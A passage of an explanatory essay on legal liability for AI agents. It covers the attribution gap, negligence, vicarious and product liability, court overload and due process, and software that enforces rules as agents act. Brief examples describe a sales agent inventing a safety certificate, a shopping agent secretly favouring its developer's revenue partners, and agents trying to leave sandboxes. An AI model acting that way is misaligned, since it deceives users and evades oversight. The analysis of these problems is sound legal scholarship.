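Blycha and colleagues use the term "legal attribution gap" for the legal difficulty of connecting an agent's act to a responsible person. They list six questions that should have a legal answer for every act.

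Suppose a clinic loses $90,000 of vaccines because its cold room got too warm. The landlord's energy agent had cut the power for three hours to save money. It did so because a booking company's agent listed the room as empty, and that agent had relied on a courier's agent, which wrongly reported that the vaccines would arrive the next day. For the landlord's agent, the answers might be as follows:

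| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| For which legal person did the agent act? | The landlord, or a contractor that runs the building |
| Did that person have the authority to do this, and pass it on to the agent? | The lease lets the landlord manage the power, but may not mention cold rooms |
| Did that person have legal capacity? | Yes, though the answer might differ if a child had been using an agent |
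| What rights and obligations follow? | The landlord may owe the clinic compensation |
| Can anyone enforce them? | Only if the clinic can find the right company and get its records |
| Who is liable, and for how much? | Three companies may each blame the other two |

Existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. Blycha and colleagues argue that neither these protocols nor the courts can answer any of the six questions at the speed at which agents act. They propose that software answer the questions as the agent acts (discussed in a later section).

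The law may not need answers so quickly. Most acts harm nobody, so nobody will ever ask who is liable for them. When an act does cause harm, a court can work out who is liable months later, as it does after a car crash, provided someone kept good records. Kolt points out that developers can design agents to record their activities in detail, although an agent's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached a decision. The problem is most serious when no record connects the agent to an owner, or when the agent keeps causing harm while people look for its owner.

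### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, a victim generally has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a foreseeable kind of harm. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone intended the harm.

Some other claims depend on what a person knew or intended. Suppose a shop tells its sales agent to increase revenue, and the agent invents a safety certificate for a ladder. A customer relies on the certificate and falls. If a human salesman had knowingly lied, the customer could sue for fraud. But the shop didn't know about the lie and, as with the underpriced camera, the agent may have no knowledge that a court could attribute to the shop. The customer may have to sue for negligence instead, and show what the shop should have done to prevent the lie.

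The shop might reply that nobody could have foreseen what its agent would do. Kolt doubts that the usual requirement of foreseeability suits agents whose behaviour is so hard to predict. But Blycha and colleagues point out that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. This weakens the shop's defence, at least for familiar kinds of harm. A company that lets an agent tidy its clients' files can foresee that some may be lost, even if it would never have guessed that the agent would mistake the only backup for a duplicate. Each published incident also makes it harder for the next deployer to claim surprise.

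Proving a lack of reasonable care may be a bigger obstacle. The defendant usually holds the test results and logs, and hiring an expert to interpret them might cost more than the claim is worth. Courts also have little settled practice to compare the defendant's conduct with.

Even a sensible standard of care could have bad effects. The law of agency expects more from people with special skills, so a specialised tax agent might have to meet a higher standard than a general-purpose agent that fills in the same form. Kolt worries that wealthy developers would therefore avoid building specialised agents. Smaller companies might build them instead, with less money to make them safe.

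### Vicarious liability

Under vicarious liability, an employer generally has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. If courts applied this rule to AI agents, a victim wouldn't need to prove that the deployer had been careless.

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong, but an AI agent has no legal personality and so can't commit one. A court could get around this difficulty by asking whether the same conduct would have been wrongful if a person had done it.

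Another difficulty is that an employer's liability often depends on how much control it had. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who warns that under such a rule operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs. A company that supervised its agent carefully might have to pay, while one that told its agent to "increase profits" and left it alone might not.

Courts may well avoid this result. An analysis by the law firm Gamma Law, reported in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, but They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes*, expects courts to treat a payment an agent makes under delegated authority as if the user had made it. The firm warns that "broad instructions create broad exposure", so telling an agent to "increase profits" would make the company responsible for more of what the agent does.

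It may also be unclear whom an AI agent acts for. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes a shopping agent that follows instructions the user never sees and favours retailers who share revenue with its developer. The legal scholar Christina Lee calls such developers "shadow principals". They influence the agent's actions, but agency law has no category for them, so courts lack a clear basis for imposing some of the duties that would protect users and other people.

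AI agents can also create or hire other agents. Under the American law of agency, a human agent can normally do this only if the principal consents or there is an emergency. If an AI agent creates 50 helpers and one causes harm, the principal could argue that it never authorised any helpers.

### Product liability and strict liability

Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for harm caused by a defect in its product. This could let victims claim from the developer of an AI agent. Kolt suggests allocating liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. Both criteria will often favor holding the developer liable, since it tends to have more money than the deployer and to know more about the model. Blycha and colleagues note that Anthropic has warned investors that it could face claims over its agents' actions even where a customer configured or supervised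 the agent.

A defect can be harder to identify in an AI agent than in a kettle that explodes. An agent that books a million trips correctly and one disastrously wrong may be working as designed, and may make fewer mistakes than a human travel agent. Maarten Herbosch, another scholar discussed by The Regulatory Review, proposes treating flawed training data as a manufacturing defect. He believes that tort law needs only targeted changes for AI, and that proving causation raises problems similar to those courts already handle in medical cases. His proposal would help when someone can trace a mistake to particular data, which may be rare.

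A developer can also blame the deployer, who may have added instructions, tools or further training. Product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, but agents that shop and make payments will more often cause financial losses, which product liability usually excludes.

Strict liability avoids arguments about defects and carelessness. Many places already apply it to companies that blast rock with explosives. If it also applied to AI agents, the victim would only need to show that an agent caused the harm and who was responsible for the agent. But large numbers of fast-acting agents make these the hardest things to show. Blycha and colleagues also fear that strict liability would discourage companies from using agents unless they could manage and insure the risk.

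### Several agents and one loss

In the clinic's case, the vaccines would have survived if any one of the three agents had acted differently. Each agent relied on information that looked reasonable, so perhaps none of the companies was especially careless. Kolt calls this the "many hands" problem, a term scholars have long used for harms to which many people each contributed a little.

Under joint and several liability, the clinic could collect the whole $90,000 from any company that was liable, and that company could then ask the others to contribute. Courts have even helped victims who couldn't say who hurt them. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired toward a third man, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one of them could prove that the shot wasn't his. But the injured man knew who had been shooting, while the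 clinic may not know that the booking company's agent was involved.

Sharing a loss can also weaken the incentive to prevent it. Suppose the three companies would each pay $30,000, and any one of them could have prevented the loss with checks costing $40,000. The checks would save the group $50,000, but a company that bought them alone would spend $10,000 more than it saved. The companies could agree to split the cost, though this is unlikely if their agents deal with each other for only a few seconds.

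### What a deployer can expect to pay

Once an agent has caused harm, a simple formula gives the payment that its deployer can expect to make:

expected payment = chance of being held liable × the smaller of the harm and the deployer's wealth

Wealth is in the formula because a court can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it can't pay what a court orders. A deployer has too little legal reason to be careful if either its chance of being held liable or its wealth is too low.

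Suppose a company runs an agent that pays household bills. A faulty update makes it pay a day late, and 2 million customers each get a $5 late fee. The total harm is $10 million, which the company could afford. A $100,000 test of the update would have revealed the fault.

As with the spice jars, hardly anyone will sue over so little. If one customer in 10,000 does, the company pays 200 people a total of $1,000:

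0.0001 × $10,000,000 = $1,000

Under the law alone, the company saves $99,000 by not testing. It might test anyway to avoid losing customers, but that depends on customers noticing the fee and knowing what caused it.

In the second case, the defendant is certain to be held liable but has too little money to pay for the harm. A start-up with $200,000 runs an agent that submits fixes to free software used by thousands of companies. A bad fix could wipe records at 500 of these companies within minutes, at a cost of $100,000 each, or $50 million in total. The victims would then share the start-up's $200,000 and get $400 each.

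Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1 percent a year, and a $20,000 safety system would cut it to 0.1 percent. The system would prevent an average of $450,000 of harm a year. What the start-up saves by buying it depends on how much it could be made to pay:

| Deployer's wealth | Expected yearly payment without the system | With the system | Saving | Worth $20,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $2,000 | $200 | $1,800 | No |
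| $5 million | $50,000 | $5,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| $50 million | $500,000 | $50,000 | $450,000 | Yes |

The break-even point is about $2.2 million. Any company with less than that would save money by going without the safety system, even if it was certain to lose in court.

Small companies have always been able to cause more harm than they could pay for, but three employees working by hand can usually do only limited damage. With AI agents, the same three people could cause 1,000 times as much harm without having any more money to pay for it. This is probably the strongest argument for the view that liability will fail, because it holds even if every court works perfectly.

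### Ways to restore the threat of paying

People who think liability will survive have answers to several of these problems. To deal with the lack of intention, the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) to judge AI agents by objective standards, such as reasonable care, and to hold the people and companies behind the agents to those standards. In the ladder case, a court could presume that the shop intended the foreseeable results of its agent's statement, or ask whether the shop took reasonable steps to reduce the risk of false statements. Kolt quotes their view that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent instead of a human one.

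This is a convincing answer to the problem of intention. Courts already judge people by objective standards in much of the law, and companies have no minds of their own either. But this answer doesn't help a victim who can't find the deployer, or who finds that the deployer has no money.

Class actions deal with the late fees. A lawyer who would never take a $5 case may take a $10 million one for a share of the money. If a class action had a 30 percent chance of success, the company's expected payment would rise from $1,000 to $3 million. Testing the update would then clearly be worthwhile, even if most customers never collected their $5.

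Companies in the United States, however, can often prevent class actions with a contract clause that requires customers to bring claims individually in private arbitration. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), a couple tried to bring a class action after paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. The US Supreme Court held that federal law prevented California from refusing to enforce such a clause.

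A regulator can act without any victim suing, and it can set fines high enough to make up for the wrongdoers it never catches. If it catches one company in four, it can fine each company it catches four times the harm. The bill-paying company would then expect to pay a quarter of $40 million, or $10 million, which equals the harm. A bigger fine does nothing to deter the start-up, which couldn't pay even a small part of the original loss.

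For the start-up, the most promising solution is compulsory insurance, which many countries already impose on drivers. Suppose the start-up had to carry $5 million of cover. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be about $50,000 a year without the safety system and $5,000 with it. The start-up would buy the system to save $45,000 a year on insurance, and its victims would have $5 million to share instead of $200,000. This works only if the insurer can check that the system is in place and estimate how much it helps, and if the state can find deployers who don't buy insurance. Making a wealthy developer liable alongside the start-up would have a similar effect.

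### The law in December 2026

The new EU Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, and a company that develops an AI agent or sells it under its own brand as the manufacturer. That company is liable for harm caused by a defect even if it wasn't at fault, and its contracts can't exclude this liability. Under the directive, a court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively difficult for the victim to prove.

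The directive covers injuries, psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data that people don't use for work, but not purely financial losses. ActuIA contrasts this with a warning by JPMorgan Chase in October that customers who give an agent their login details will be responsible for any money it loses. Of the examples in this section, only the fall from the ladder would qualify, because the late fees are financial losses and the vaccines and wiped records belong to businesses.

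National law may also be late. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet put its bill before parliament. Victims can't normally rely on a directive alone when suing a private company, so some Austrians may have to wait. Januschewsky adds that the new rules abolish the €500 that people had to bear themselves when claiming for damaged property. This makes smaller claims possible, but they may not be worth bringing alone.

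The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made fault easier to prove in claims outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025. The Italian MEP Brando Benifei is among those who have since called for new legislation. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviews him about the gaps that the withdrawal left. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that members of the European Parliament were divided in October 2026 over whether to bring such rules back.

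Since 1 January 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing, in lawsuits over harm from it, that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that it wasn't foreseeable or that someone else was at fault, and the victim still has to prove the rest of the claim.

Other American proposals would go further but are not yet law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on the risks of AI, has published a model state bill that would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable. The bill would also allow class actions and ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, which would remove the main obstacle in the late-fees case. A separate model bill from the institute (2026) would classify these models as products and permit joint and several liability among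 the companies involved in supplying them, which might help victims like the clinic.

An Illinois bill would do almost the opposite by protecting developers of advanced models from liability for "critical harms" that they didn't cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they published a safety protocol and a transparency report, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. The bill went back to a Senate committee in May 2026. Under this rule, even a wealthy developer would expect to pay nothing for most accidents of this kind, even if it had been careless.

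In Congress, Senator Mark Warner has introduced the AI AGENT Act. The Regulatory Review reports that it would require consumer agents to have documented, limited and revocable permission from the user, and to keep records of their actions. These records could help victims find out who authorised an act. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's proposed CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

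The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican in the House of Representatives, would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. This would fit the start-up case quite well, because the victims could claim from the company that built the model. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the draft's liability rules ambitious but criticises its timetable. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it immediately, victims would probably have to rely on state law until the middle of 2028.

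## The view that the right to a hearing fails first

Some people expect the right to a hearing to fail first because it depends on human attention, which courts can't increase as quickly as people can increase the number of claims. An AI agent can prepare a claim, but a judge still has to read it and give the other side a chance to answer. Class actions, easier rules of proof and rights to sue developers would all send more claims to court.

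Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, compare the courts with *Clarkesworld*, a science-fiction magazine. In February 2023 it received five times its usual number of submissions because people were using language models to write stories, and it temporarily stopped taking submissions. A magazine can also hire more editors, but American federal courts can't turn cases away wholesale, and only Congress can add permanent federal judges.

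### Minutes to write, hours to answer

Suppose a man can prepare a claim in ten minutes with an agent's help, and each claim takes the judge three hours and the defendant company five. In an eight-hour day he could prepare 48 claims, which would take up 144 hours of the judge's time and 240 hours of the company's. This doesn't require malice, since 48 people with one complaint each would have the same effect.

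Individual filings can also get longer. Schmitz and colleagues mention letters of more than 4,000 pages in lawsuits before German social courts, which hear disputes about benefits. At two minutes a page, one such letter would take more than 133 hours to read.

Judges also have to check citations they used to take on trust. In *GenAI is changing how self-represented parties engage with Canada's courts* (Mach, 2026), Alberta judge Steven Hinkley says he used to read a brief and follow the argument. Now he must also find out whether the cases it cites exist and support the point.

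Hinkley finds that filings from litigants without a lawyer now look the way they should, though the arguments are no better. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Superior Court of Quebec, says the improved appearance makes the initial sorting of documents harder. A muddled, handwritten claim used to give staff a quick, though often unfair, hint that it might need help or might be hopeless.

Defendants can also lose their chance to be heard. If a small shop receives 30 claims in a month and misses the deadline on one, the court may enter a default judgment, meaning the shop loses because it did not respond. The shop could use an agent to draft its answers. Both sides would then save time, but the judge would have more documents to read.

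### What a fair hearing has to include

According to the US Supreme Court, due process requires a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". How much that involves depends on the case. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the court held that a state had to offer a fairly full hearing before it stopped someone's welfare payments. The person was entitled to:

- notice of the reasons
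- a chance to speak and to question hostile witnesses
- a lawyer, if they could get one
- an impartial decision-maker
- a decision based only on the law and the evidence at the hearing
- a statement of the reasons for the decision

Six years later the court declined to extend this to disability benefits. George Eldridge had received them since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and wrote that he seemed to have recovered. He wrote back to disagree, but his payments stopped after July. He could still have asked for a full hearing, and would have received back pay if he had won, but he argued that the hearing should have come before the payments stopped.

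Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors for deciding how much process the government owes:

- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the money and staff time that the safeguards would take

All three factors weighed against Eldridge. Disability benefits don't depend on need, so Powell thought that losing them for a time would usually do less damage than losing welfare. The decision whether to end benefits relied mainly on medical reports, which doctors can explain well in writing. Hearings would also be expensive, and if payments continued until the hearing, nearly everyone would ask for one.

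The two sides disagreed about how often the agency made mistakes. Reviewers had reversed 58.6 percent of one group of appealed decisions, but only 3.3 percent of all decisions. The lower figure counts every unappealed decision as correct, and people who are ill or short of money may well not appeal. Powell considered the figures relevant but not decisive.

### How more claims can make a shorter hearing lawful

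The number of claims affects this balance because the supply of people to hold hearings is limited. Without that limit, ten times as many hearings would cost ten times as much but also correct about ten times as many mistakes, so the balance would stay about the same.

Suppose an agency's staff can spend 30,000 hours a year on hearings. That allows three hours each if 10,000 people ask for a hearing, but only 18 minutes each if AI agents help 100,000 people ask. To keep the three-hour hearing, the agency would need another 270,000 hours or have to leave 90,000 people waiting. It could truthfully tell a court that a long hearing for one person would take time from others. Powell made a similar point when he wrote that the cost of protecting people with weak claims may "come out of the pockets of the deserving".

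A surge of weak claims could also affect the second factor. If most claims are hopeless, an extra hour spent on the average claim will seldom change the result. Powell wrote that the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions" shapes procedural rules. A person with a strong but unusual case would therefore get a procedure suited to weak claims.

Under the *Mathews* test, the amount of process the law requires can fall as the number of claims rises. The agency might therefore cut its hearings to 18 minutes and win every lawsuit about it. The wait would stay the same while the share of wrong decisions rose. The law recognises that something has gone wrong when a debtor doesn't pay or an injured person gets no compensation, but it would not do so here.

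But Powell said that cost alone doesn't settle the question, and he treated notice and a chance to answer as essential. He also relied on the full hearing that Eldridge could have had afterwards. If that later hearing also shrank to 18 minutes, the government's position would be harder to defend.

### Private platforms

Due process mainly limits the state, so the US Constitution does not generally require private companies to give anyone a hearing. The US Supreme Court applied the same principle to free speech in 2019, in a case where two film-makers argued that a private company running New York's public access television channels had banned them for their views. *First Amendment Leading Case* (2019), a Harvard Law Review comment, lists three ways the Constitution can come to bind a private body: the state can compel its action, become entwined in running it, or delegate a public function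 to it.

These exceptions are narrow. *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) explains that a government licence, contract or monopoly doesn't make a company part of the state unless the company performs a function that traditionally only the government has performed. Heavy regulation doesn't automatically do so either.

If a marketplace's software classifies a seller as a fraud in one second and freezes her account, she has no constitutional right to a hearing. Any right to complain must come from her contract or a statute. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, requires all but the smallest online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on such complaints.

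Overloaded courts have a reason to welcome private complaint systems, because every dispute a platform resolves is one fewer for a judge. But the people in those disputes may lose due process even though no court refused to hear them.

### Who loses when a court can't hear everyone

A court with too many claims can let the queue grow, make claims harder to bring, or spend less time on each one.

A longer queue hurts whoever must manage without the disputed money or property. When Eldridge's case reached the Supreme Court, people waited more than a year after their benefits ended for a decision following a full hearing. Justice Brennan noted in dissent that the Eldridges had lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and that the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay would not have undone those harms. In a private dispute, a long queue lets whoever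 holds the money keep using it without paying interest.

Friction is anything that makes a claim harder or more expensive to bring, such as fees, filing limits and compulsory visits. According to Schmitz and colleagues, it deters poorer people and those with fewer digital skills the most. Some kinds of friction will also stop working, because an agent can fill in a complicated form in seconds and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from bots, are no longer reliable. Fees and compulsory visits should work for longer, but they are particularly hard on people who have no savings or can't leave work.

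Shorter hearings are worst for people whose cases are unusual or depend on whether the judge believes them. In *Goldberg*, the Supreme Court rejected purely written procedures for welfare partly because many recipients couldn't write well enough to make their case. AI may now help with the writing, but it doesn't give judges more time to ask questions that would reveal an agency's mistake.

In October 2026, Justice Susan Griffin of the British Columbia Court of Appeal ruled in *1182573 B.C. Ltd. v Gerber*, a civil case in which a man without a lawyer said he had used AI to prepare his submissions. She described judges as "a limited human resource" (quoted in Mach, 2026, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*). She wrote that they can't give unlimited attention to irrelevant AI-generated submissions and won't always have time to explain at length why an AI-generated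 argument is baseless.

Judges have always passed over irrelevant arguments, so the ruling doesn't take away anyone's hearing. But written reasons show the losing side that the judge considered its argument, and they let a higher court check the decision. If judges explain less because they are short of time, a litigant with one good point buried in 60 pages may never learn whether the judge noticed it.

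The ruling is weaker evidence about how much of the pressure comes from AI. Griffin pointed to no specific AI errors in the parties' submissions, and only suspected that AI had produced some of the long, incomprehensible filings she had seen elsewhere. Alex Mok, a Vancouver lawyer, told Mach that the province already has too few judges for its daily applications, for several reasons besides AI. A Florida appeal court similarly warned in September that busy courts "can drown in a flood of filings". However, *Judges Warn That AI-Generated Lawslop Is Getting So Bad* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the lawyer whose motion prompted that warning denies using AI for court filings.

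### The case that hearings will survive

Schmitz and colleagues do not expect AI-assisted requests to be a severe operational problem for governments. Public bodies responded to 56 percent of the surges in their study, usually with small measures that seem to have worked. When a Japanese public consultation received a flood of comments, officials blocked submissions by internet address. Friction also contained the surges that followed earlier changes in technology. A court could limit how many claims each person may file without affecting anyone who has only one. It would need a reliable way to check identity to stop people from filing extra claims under other names.

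Many of the new claims may also have merit and come from people the courts used to exclude. The Supreme Court of Canada said in 2014 that ordinary Canadians could not afford to take civil disputes to court, as Jason Ward recalls in CBA National's *Courts have an AI problem. The solution is more and better AI* (2026).

Shah and Levy offer some support for this. The share of self-represented cases in American federal courts has risen sharply, but their outcomes suggest that their quality has changed little. If so, good claims have probably increased along with bad ones. Paquette also told Mach that clearer filings benefit judges as well as litigants.

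Courts can use AI too. The British Columbia Court of Appeal is considering it for transcription and summaries, according to Canadian Lawyer's *How Canada's courts are regulating, using, and evaluating generative AI*. Ward wants courts to go further and give litigants an AI tool that the court controls. Litigants could then get more reliable answers than a general chatbot gives, and might cite fewer invented cases.

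AI could help judges a great deal, but probably not without limit. Suppose a judge spends six hours on a case reading, checking citations and drafting, and four hours hearing the parties and deciding. If AI did all the reading, checking and drafting, the judge could handle two and a half times as many cases. If the number of cases rose tenfold, there would still be four times as many as the judge could hear.

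Current rules allow less than that. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes guidelines that Quebec's courts adopted after a newspaper reported fake cases in a judge's decision. Judges there may use AI to translate or correct their own writing and to find information in a set of sources, but not to assess evidence, reason about the law or draft their reasons. Courts could escape the limit by letting software decide cases, but the parties would then no longer get a hearing before a person.

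### What happened when employment tribunals charged fees

Even if friction controls the number of claims, it may do so by keeping out people who deserve to win. Employment tribunals in England, Wales and Scotland were free to use until July 2013, when the government introduced fees. A single claimant then had to pay £390 for a simple claim, such as one for unpaid wages, and £1,200 for a complex one, such as unfair dismissal. The government wanted users to bear more of the tribunals' cost, and also hoped to discourage weak claims.

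In *R (on the application of UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*, Lord Reed (2017) reviewed the effects of the fees. Claims fell by 66 to 70 percent, although the Ministry of Justice thought an improving economy would explain a fall of only about 8 percent. Claims for small sums fell the most. Before the fees, 34 percent of successful race discrimination claims led to awards of less than £3,000, and three years later only 8 percent did. Some survey respondents said the fee was as much as the money they were owed.

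The fees did not filter out weak claims either, since a smaller proportion of claims succeeded after the fees came in. People with low incomes could apply for a reduction, but a couple with £3,000 in savings had to pay the full fee, whatever their income.

UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017) reports that the UK Supreme Court unanimously found the fees unlawful because they interfered unjustifiably with access to justice. A court can therefore recognise this kind of failure as a breach. But the ruling took four years, and judges had dismissed the first challenge partly because there was not yet enough evidence of harm. The ruling also rested on the limits of a minister's powers, so Parliament might be able to impose similar fees through a clearly worded act.

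### A $100 fee and a $200 claim

Suppose a company uses agents to file thousands of weak claims for $1,000 each. One in ten succeeds, and each costs $2 to prepare. Without a fee, the company can expect to gain $98 per claim:

0.1 × $1,000 − $2 = $98

A fee of $100 turns this into a loss of $2, so the company stops and the court's queue shrinks.

A client owes a cleaner $200 and refuses to pay. The cleaner has an 80 percent chance of winning, but would have to give up four hours of work at $20 an hour. The table compares her claim with the company's and with a lawyer's doubtful claim for $5,000, which costs $300 to prepare.

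| Claim | Chance of winning | Expected gain with no fee | With a $100 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's bulk claim for $1,000 | 10% | $98 | −$2 |
| Cleaner's claim for $200 | 80% | $80 | −$20 |
| Lawyer's claim for $5,000 | 30% | $1,200 | $1,100 |

The cleaner has the strongest case of the three, and the fee stops her from bringing it but hardly affects the lawyer. If her other clients learn that nobody sues over $200, they also have less reason to pay her.

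A better fee would rise with the value of the claim, as fees for small claims in the English county courts do. At 10 percent, the company would still face a $100 fee on each claim and stop filing, while the cleaner would pay $20 and could expect to come out $60 ahead. But this works only because the company's claims are so weak. If 40 percent of them succeeded, perhaps because busy defendants failed to respond, the fee would have to be about 40 percent to stop them. The cleaner would then pay $80, which is all she could expect to win.

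The court could return the fee to anyone who wins. That would help the cleaner more than the company, because she is more likely to win, though she would still have to find the money first. If the client had to repay the fee instead, she might never get it back. Lord Reed cites a study from just before tribunal fees were introduced, which found that 35 percent of successful claimants received nothing even after trying to enforce the award.

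A fee that rose with the size of the claim, was refunded to winners and exempted people with little money would probably do limited harm. The British government had more than two years to design such a fee after announcing its plans in January 2011. It chose flat fees, and its lawyers could not explain to the Supreme Court how it had arrived at the amounts. A government facing a sudden surge of claims would have much less time to design its fees.

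## The view that rules must be enforced by software as agents act

When someone tries to spend $600 on a bank card with a daily limit of $500, the payment fails, and nobody has to sue or prove a loss. This is a simple form of runtime enforcement, in which software checks an act against a rule as it happens and blocks it if it breaks the rule. Blycha and colleagues argue that much more of the law will have to work this way once AI agents do business faster than any court can follow.

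A rule against adding goods the customer never asked for would have kept the $6 spice jars out of every basket. Holding back untested fixes would have protected the companies whose records the start-up's agent wiped, no matter how little money the start-up had.

Fewer mistakes would also mean fewer lawsuits. In the first section's busiest scenario, 10 billion purchases led to 100,000 court cases. If checks prevented 95 percent of the disputes, the courts would receive 5,000.

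The checks would also make mistakes. If they wrongly blocked one lawful purchase in 10,000, a million would fail, and some of those buyers would complain.

People are too slow to check agents' actions themselves. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned of machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that their users can't step in before the action is complete. Blycha and colleagues conclude that the people responsible for an agent must make their decisions in advance, like an investor who sets the price at which a computer will sell shares.

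Companies already use software to confine agents. NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform, announced in September 2026, runs each agent in a sealed-off environment. If an agent tries to leave, NVIDIA says the platform can quarantine it within milliseconds. But the deployer alone writes the rules, which mainly limit the systems an agent can reach. As Blycha and colleagues point out, an agent could still spend too much at a supplier it is allowed to contact.

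### An order of coffee under the Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues call their design the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. In the example from the section on contracts, a café chain and a coffee roaster have a contract that lets their agents trade up to 500 kg at a time. The chain has told its agent to buy 50 kg a week.

The chain first registers its agent with an independent registry, which gives the agent an identity and ties it to the chain as the legally responsible company. The public record contains no names, but the registrar knows who is behind each agent. The roaster learns who is behind the chain's agent from the credentials the agent presents or from the roaster's contract with the chain.

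The chain then attaches two ordinary legal documents to the agent, a mandate that sets out what the chain allows the agent to do and the contract with the roaster. Some clauses in both documents are also written as code.

Before the agent places an order, a separate piece of software called a "legal interlock" confirms that this is the registered agent and checks the order against both sets of terms. For the first order of the week, the results would be:

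| Order | Contract limit of 500 kg | Chain's own limit of 50 kg | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg | Within | Within | Allow |
| 400 kg | Within | Over | Escalate to a person at the chain |
| 600 kg | Over | Over | Deny |

The 400 kg order in the earlier section caused trouble because the parties had to work out afterwards whether it was "unexpected". When software enforces the rules, the order waits until somebody at the chain approves it.

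The software records which agent acted, which version of the terms applied, the result and the time. It also keeps a digital fingerprint of the message, which can later prove that a copy is genuine. A numerical rule always gives the same result for the same input, so an auditor can repeat the check. The roaster's software keeps its own record, and the system compares the two. This comparison normally happens after the order has gone through, so it can reveal a disagreement but not prevent one. For riskier acts, the parties can require both sides' software to approve first.

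When the software escalates an order, a named person sees the exact action the agent has proposed. If that person approves, the software lets through only that order. Blycha and colleagues expect a machine-learning component to learn from these decisions. It could make the checks stricter on its own, but a person would have to approve any loosening.

Careful human review depends on how many orders are escalated. If agents place 10,000 orders a night and 1 percent need a decision, reviewing those 100 orders takes five hours at three minutes each. At 5 percent it takes 25 hours, and the reviewer will probably start approving orders without reading them. The design can respond to too many escalations by narrowing what the agent may do or requiring a second approver, but Blycha and colleagues accept that the design can't make anyone review an order carefully.

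Finally, the chain can revoke the agent's authority, which cancels its credentials and those of any helpers it has created. The roaster's software rejects their orders once it receives the update. If the roaster's connection is down, its software may accept the old credentials until they expire. If credentials last an hour, an agent placing ten orders a second could place up to 36,000 more. The chain and the roaster can specify in their contract who bears that loss.

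### A spending cap and "reasonable notice"

A spending cap suits this kind of checking very well. Blycha and colleagues give an example in which an agent with authority to spend up to A$50,000 on data licences tries to make an A$12,000 purchase. The seller's software confirms that the agent is registered, that nobody has revoked its authority and that the price is within the limit, then allows the sale.

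Suppose the café chain caps its agent's spending at $5,000 a day, and by noon the agent has spent $4,600. The software allows a $300 order, which brings the total to $4,900. It then blocks a $200 order because that would bring the total to $5,100.

Even a cap needs careful drafting. The chain has to decide whether the total includes tax, delivery and orders that the roaster later cancels. The architecture prevents any helper from having a higher limit than the agent that created it, but if the agent creates ten helpers with $5,000 each, they could spend $50,000 between them. Applying one cap to all of them requires each check to look up a shared running total, which takes time and a working connection.

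Now suppose the contract lets either side end it on "reasonable notice". The chain finds a cheaper supplier and tells its agent to give the roaster 14 days' notice. The roaster has just bought four months' worth of beans for the chain. Software can't determine whether 14 days is reasonable just by counting the days, because the answer may depend on how long the two companies have dealt with each other, what is usual in the coffee trade and how quickly the roaster could find another buyer.

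The companies could replace "reasonable notice" with "30 days", which software can check. That would change the agreement, and 30 days would be too short in some circumstances and too long in others.

Blycha and colleagues would keep the words and add a separate rule, such as one that blocks any notice of less than 14 days. The rule doesn't have to mean the same as the words. In their example, a duty to act "as a good agent" is paired with a rule that the agent must call home five times a day to ask how many cinema tickets to buy.

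Under the 14-day rule, the chain's notice would go through. A court could still decide later that the roaster deserved 60 days' notice, because the contract's wording overrides the code in a dispute unless the parties agree otherwise. The companies could also name a person or an AI model to judge whether a notice is reasonable before the agent sends it. By default, that judgment is advisory and does not bind the checking software.

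The code would therefore block a notice of one hour and leave harder cases to a person or a court. Public law also has some rules that suit code and others that need human judgment. Researchers had written the British Nationality Act 1981 as a computer program by 1986, but Blycha and colleagues find that most projects to turn legislation into code are still pilots and deal with matters such as tax and eligibility for benefits. Runtime checks could prevent many disputes about prices, dates and quantities, but far fewer about whether an advertisement was misleading or a repair took too long.

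### Missing tests and commercial interests

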